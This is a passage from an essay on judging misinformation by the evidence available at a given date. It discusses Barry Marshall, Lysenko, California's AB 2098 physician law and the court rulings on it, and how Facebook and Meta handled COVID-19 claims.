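This defence works less well for Barry Marshall, who had new evidence by 1984. If evidence counts only once the profession accepts it, his claim was misinformation until his colleagues were persuaded. If evidence counts according to its quality, a fair judge in 1984 would have called the question open, because the case for bacteria was already growing. Only the second reading of the definition treats Marshall reasonably, and it is also the one that lets the committee condemn eugenics.

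The word "misinformation" adds to the problem, because most people who hear it will think the claim is false. A judge can avoid this by saying "contrary to the evidence available in 1960" instead.

Judges who use the older definition also have to rely on the evidence of the day, since they have no other way to find out what is false. If new evidence overturns a verdict, they have to say that they made a mistake, whereas a judge with a dated standard can say that the verdict was right when they gave it. That defense is fair if the judge weighed the evidence properly, but it can also become an excuse for having weighed it badly.

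### Relative to evidence

A dated verdict is relative to a body of evidence, but this doesn't make the truth relative. Suppose a dealer puts a card from a full pack face down on the table. For all you know, the chance that it is the ace of spades is 1 in 52. Your friend has seen that it is black, so for your friend the chance is 1 in 26. Both figures are correct given what each of you knows, and either of you can check the other's arithmetic. Whether the card is the ace of spades doesn't depend on what either of you knows.

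The claim that the evidence of 1950 favoured 48 chromosomes is relative to evidence in the same way. Anyone can check it, and its truth doesn't vary from person to person. An epistemic relativist would add that two people with the same evidence could disagree about what it supports without either being mistaken. The committee's definition doesn't require that view. The committee thinks scientific methods lead to more accurate descriptions of the world over time, which a relativist would accept only as a judgment by scientists' own standards.

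The committee chose scientific evidence over scripture or tradition, so its verdicts, like "misinformation by system S", leave open whether its standards are a good guide to the truth. Relativists and their opponents can therefore both use the definition.

A standard that relies on "accepted" evidence could still be relativist. Soviet biologists officially accepted Lysenko's doctrine in 1948. If evidence counts only because a community accepts it, then the geneticists who lost their posts were spreading misinformation in Moscow, while colleagues who said the same things in London were not. Anyone who wants to say that Lysenko's supporters misled people has to judge the evidence by its quality, not its acceptance.

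### California's law on medical advice

In 2022 California gave a standard of this type legal force through Assembly Bill 2098, which the California Medical Association sponsored and Governor Gavin Newsom signed that autumn. From 1 January 2023, the law made it "unprofessional conduct" for a doctor to give a patient misinformation about Covid-19 as treatment or advice. Doctors can lose their licence for unprofessional conduct.

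The law defined misinformation as false information "contradicted by contemporary scientific consensus contrary to the standard of care", with no comma or "and" before "contrary". The standard of care is the skill, knowledge and care that other doctors would use in similar circumstances. A legislative report had given the example of a doctor who promoted hydroxychloroquine in public and campaigned against the vaccines. Lawmakers then narrowed the bill to what doctors tell their own patients, so the finished law would not have stopped that campaign.

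Several doctors sued, and two federal judges in California came to opposite conclusions within a month. In *McDonald v. Lawson* (2022), Judge Fred Slaughter of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused to block the law. He read the definition as three separate conditions, all of which the state would have to prove: that the information was demonstrably false, that it contradicted an existing scientific consensus, and that giving it to the patient fell below the standard of care. The state's lawyers conceded that there would be no offence if the consensus was unclear, because there would be nothing to contradict. Slaughter also held that the law regulated medical treatment and affected speech only incidentally, since doctors remained free to argue against the consensus in public.

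On this reading, the law would have covered only claims that were both false and contrary to the evidence, like the one about bleach. A doctor who made a true claim before the evidence supported it would not have broken the law, nor would one who repeated a false claim that everyone accepted. This makes the law narrower than the National Academies definition, and a narrower law is appropriate when the penalty can end a career.

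On 25 January 2023, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Høeg v. Newsom* (2023), Judge William Shubb found that the law was probably too vague to be constitutional. A law is too vague if an ordinary person can't tell what it prohibits. The doctors testified that "scientific consensus" was a poorly defined idea, which could mean the general opinion of doctors or the published guidelines of an expert group. The state offered no evidence of an established meaning, and at the hearing its lawyer declined to say what specific conduct the law might prohibit. Shubb listed the questions that the law left open:

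- Who decides whether there is a consensus?
- Whose agreement counts: that of practising doctors, professional bodies, researchers or health officials?
- Does the agreement have to exist in California, in the United States or worldwide?
- How much agreement is enough?
- How recent does it have to be to count as "contemporary"?
- Where should a doctor look to find out what it is?

Shubb cited cases in which other judges had answered the last question very differently, looking to professional associations, an international body's standards of care, federal agencies, or California's own health department. If the health department's statements could define the consensus, the state would in effect have forbidden doctors to contradict the state.

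The state replied that some consensuses are perfectly clear, for example that apples contain sugar or that a virus causes measles. Shubb thought Covid-19 was too new for these examples to help. That is too sweeping, because some claims about Covid-19 were about as well established by then, including that a virus causes it. A law listing such claims would have told doctors much more clearly what they couldn't say. But most of the advice the plaintiffs worried about, on masks, boosters and unproven treatments, did not concern claims this well established.

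Shubb also doubted that the word "false" protected anyone. He thought it "difficult, if not impossible" to separate what is true from what scientific consensus has settled, since a medical board would hardly consider a claim both settled and untrue. A settled claim can be untrue, as when scientists agreed for more than thirty years that humans have 48 chromosomes, but his prediction about medical boards is convincing. A board in 1950 would have used the same studies to decide what the consensus was and to decide that 46 was false. So Slaughter's reading would have given little protection to a doctor who was right too early, though it might have helped one who brought new evidence or whose hearing took place after opinion had changed. One of the plaintiffs, Ram Duriseti, said that early in the pandemic he had given patients breathing support without putting a tube down their throats, against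 the prevailing view.

Shubb also distinguished advice from information, which matters for any standard. "You should not get the vaccine" is advice, while "studies show that the vaccine is risky for patients like you" is information, and only information is simply true or false. The law conflated the two, as people do when they call a recommendation about mammograms misinformation.

The standard of care also depends on professional opinion, yet Shubb agreed that it was well defined, so relying on professional opinion was not in itself what made "contemporary scientific consensus" vague. Courts apply the standard of care by having expert witnesses testify about what competent doctors would have done, but they had no such procedure for "contemporary scientific consensus". Shubb thought that adding the standard of care only made the sentence "grammatically incoherent".

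Shubb's order protected only the plaintiffs and the people they represented, so the state could still apply the law to other doctors. In September 2023 the legislature repealed the law, effective 1 January 2024, a year after it began. Judge Danielle Forrest (2024), in *McDonald v. Lawson*, wrote for the federal appeals court that the repeal had left nothing to decide, and the court set Slaughter's ruling aside without saying whether it was correct. None of the four doctors in that appeal had faced discipline under the law.

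### Facebook and the man-made virus

Facebook had already been applying a similar standard to far more people. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a company page, records the changes as they happened. On 8 February 2021, after consulting WHO and others, Facebook added several "debunked" claims to those it removed, including that vaccines cause autism and that Covid-19 was "man-made or manufactured". Groups and accounts that kept sharing such claims could be removed. On 26 May, Facebook said it would no longer remove the claim that the virus was man-made, because investigations into its origin were continuing.

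The claim that the virus was man-made had not turned out to be true. Facebook moved it from "debunked" to "undecided" because, it said, people were still investigating. This suggests that "debunked" had been too strong in February. Scientists could have had good reasons then to think a man-made virus unlikely, but evidence can make a claim unlikely without refuting it.

It also mattered which claim Facebook meant. The page's words suggest a virus that somebody built or altered. Associated Press (2021) described the February ban as covering claims that the virus was created in a Chinese laboratory. Both differ from the claim that a natural virus escaped from a laboratory where researchers were studying it. Evidence that nobody had engineered the virus would count against the first two claims but not the third, and a user or a hurried moderator could easily miss the difference.

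Someone whose standard is tied to a date could defend both of Facebook's decisions by saying that the evidence was against the claim in February and less clearly so in May. To check this, an outsider would need to know what evidence Facebook relied on in February and what had changed by May. Without that record, a platform can explain any reversal by saying that the evidence changed, and outsiders cannot tell whether its original verdict was reasonable at the time or careless.

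### Asking the authorities again

By 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, was removing about 80 claims about Covid-19. In *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies*, its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg (2022), asked the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, whether Meta should label such claims or show them to fewer people instead. The Board's answer in April 2023, *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*, explains that Meta removed a claim if there was a public health emergency, the claim was false, and it was likely to contribute directly to a risk of imminent physical harm. Meta relied on health authorities such as WHO and the CDC to judge all three.

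In one sample of the correspondence that the Board saw, Meta asked a health authority whether it was false that Covid-19 vaccines cause heart attacks, and whether the claim could lead people to refuse vaccination. The authority replied that there was no evidence that the vaccines cause heart attacks. It mentioned reported cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, especially in young men and teenage boys, and then said that unfounded fear of heart attacks "or other heart conditions" could put people off vaccination. Meta had asked whether the claim was false, but a lack of evidence doesn't show that it is. A rule that followed the wording about other heart conditions could also have applied to true posts about myocarditis.

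A rule of this kind repeats any mistake the authority makes. A platform that used WHO's March 2020 tweet as its standard would have had grounds to remove posts that correctly said the virus was airborne.

Meta still allowed posts that asked questions or expressed uncertainty, such as "Do vaccines cause autism?", as well as personal stories, satire and political opinions. Someone who doubted a consensus that later proved wrong could therefore have raised the doubt, as long as they didn't state it as fact. The same exception let people imply claims without stating them, and the National Academies definition would count an implied claim as misinformation if it went against the evidence.

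From March 2020 to July 2022, Meta removed 27 million posts and other items under these rules and restored 1.3 million of them (about 5%) after users appealed. The share wrongly removed could be higher or lower, because Meta didn't review every appeal, many people probably never appealed, and a restored post may have been false even though it broke no rule.

The Board advised Meta to keep removing the claims while WHO's declaration of a global emergency lasted, but to start reassessing all 80. It found that Meta had never asked the health authorities again whether they stood by their judgments. The list also had no log of changes, so users couldn't see when Meta had added or dropped a claim. The Board wanted Meta to keep such a record, explain why it considered each claim false, and hear from scientists who disagreed. A standard tied to a date needs these requirements because, without repeated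 checks, the company is enforcing old judgments as though they were current.

In June 2023, without waiting for a full reassessment, Meta announced a "more tailored approach" to its COVID-19 misinformation rules. Engadget's *Meta rolls back COVID-19 misinformation rules in many countries* reported that the rules would no longer apply in the United States and other places where the emergency was over. Meta had removed the claim that the vaccines make people magnetic because it was both false and dangerous in an emergency. The claim was still false after the rules changed, but the emergency had ended.

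Since then, Meta has moved further away from letting experts decide. It dropped its fact-checkers in the United States and, in 2026, tested Community Notes in more countries.

Health authorities can also change their position when the evidence hasn't changed. In November 2025 the CDC, under new political leadership, rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not based on evidence, although many large studies had found no link. A platform that relied only on the CDC would have lost its reason for treating "vaccines cause autism" as false, while one that judged by the weight of the evidence would have reached the same verdict as before.
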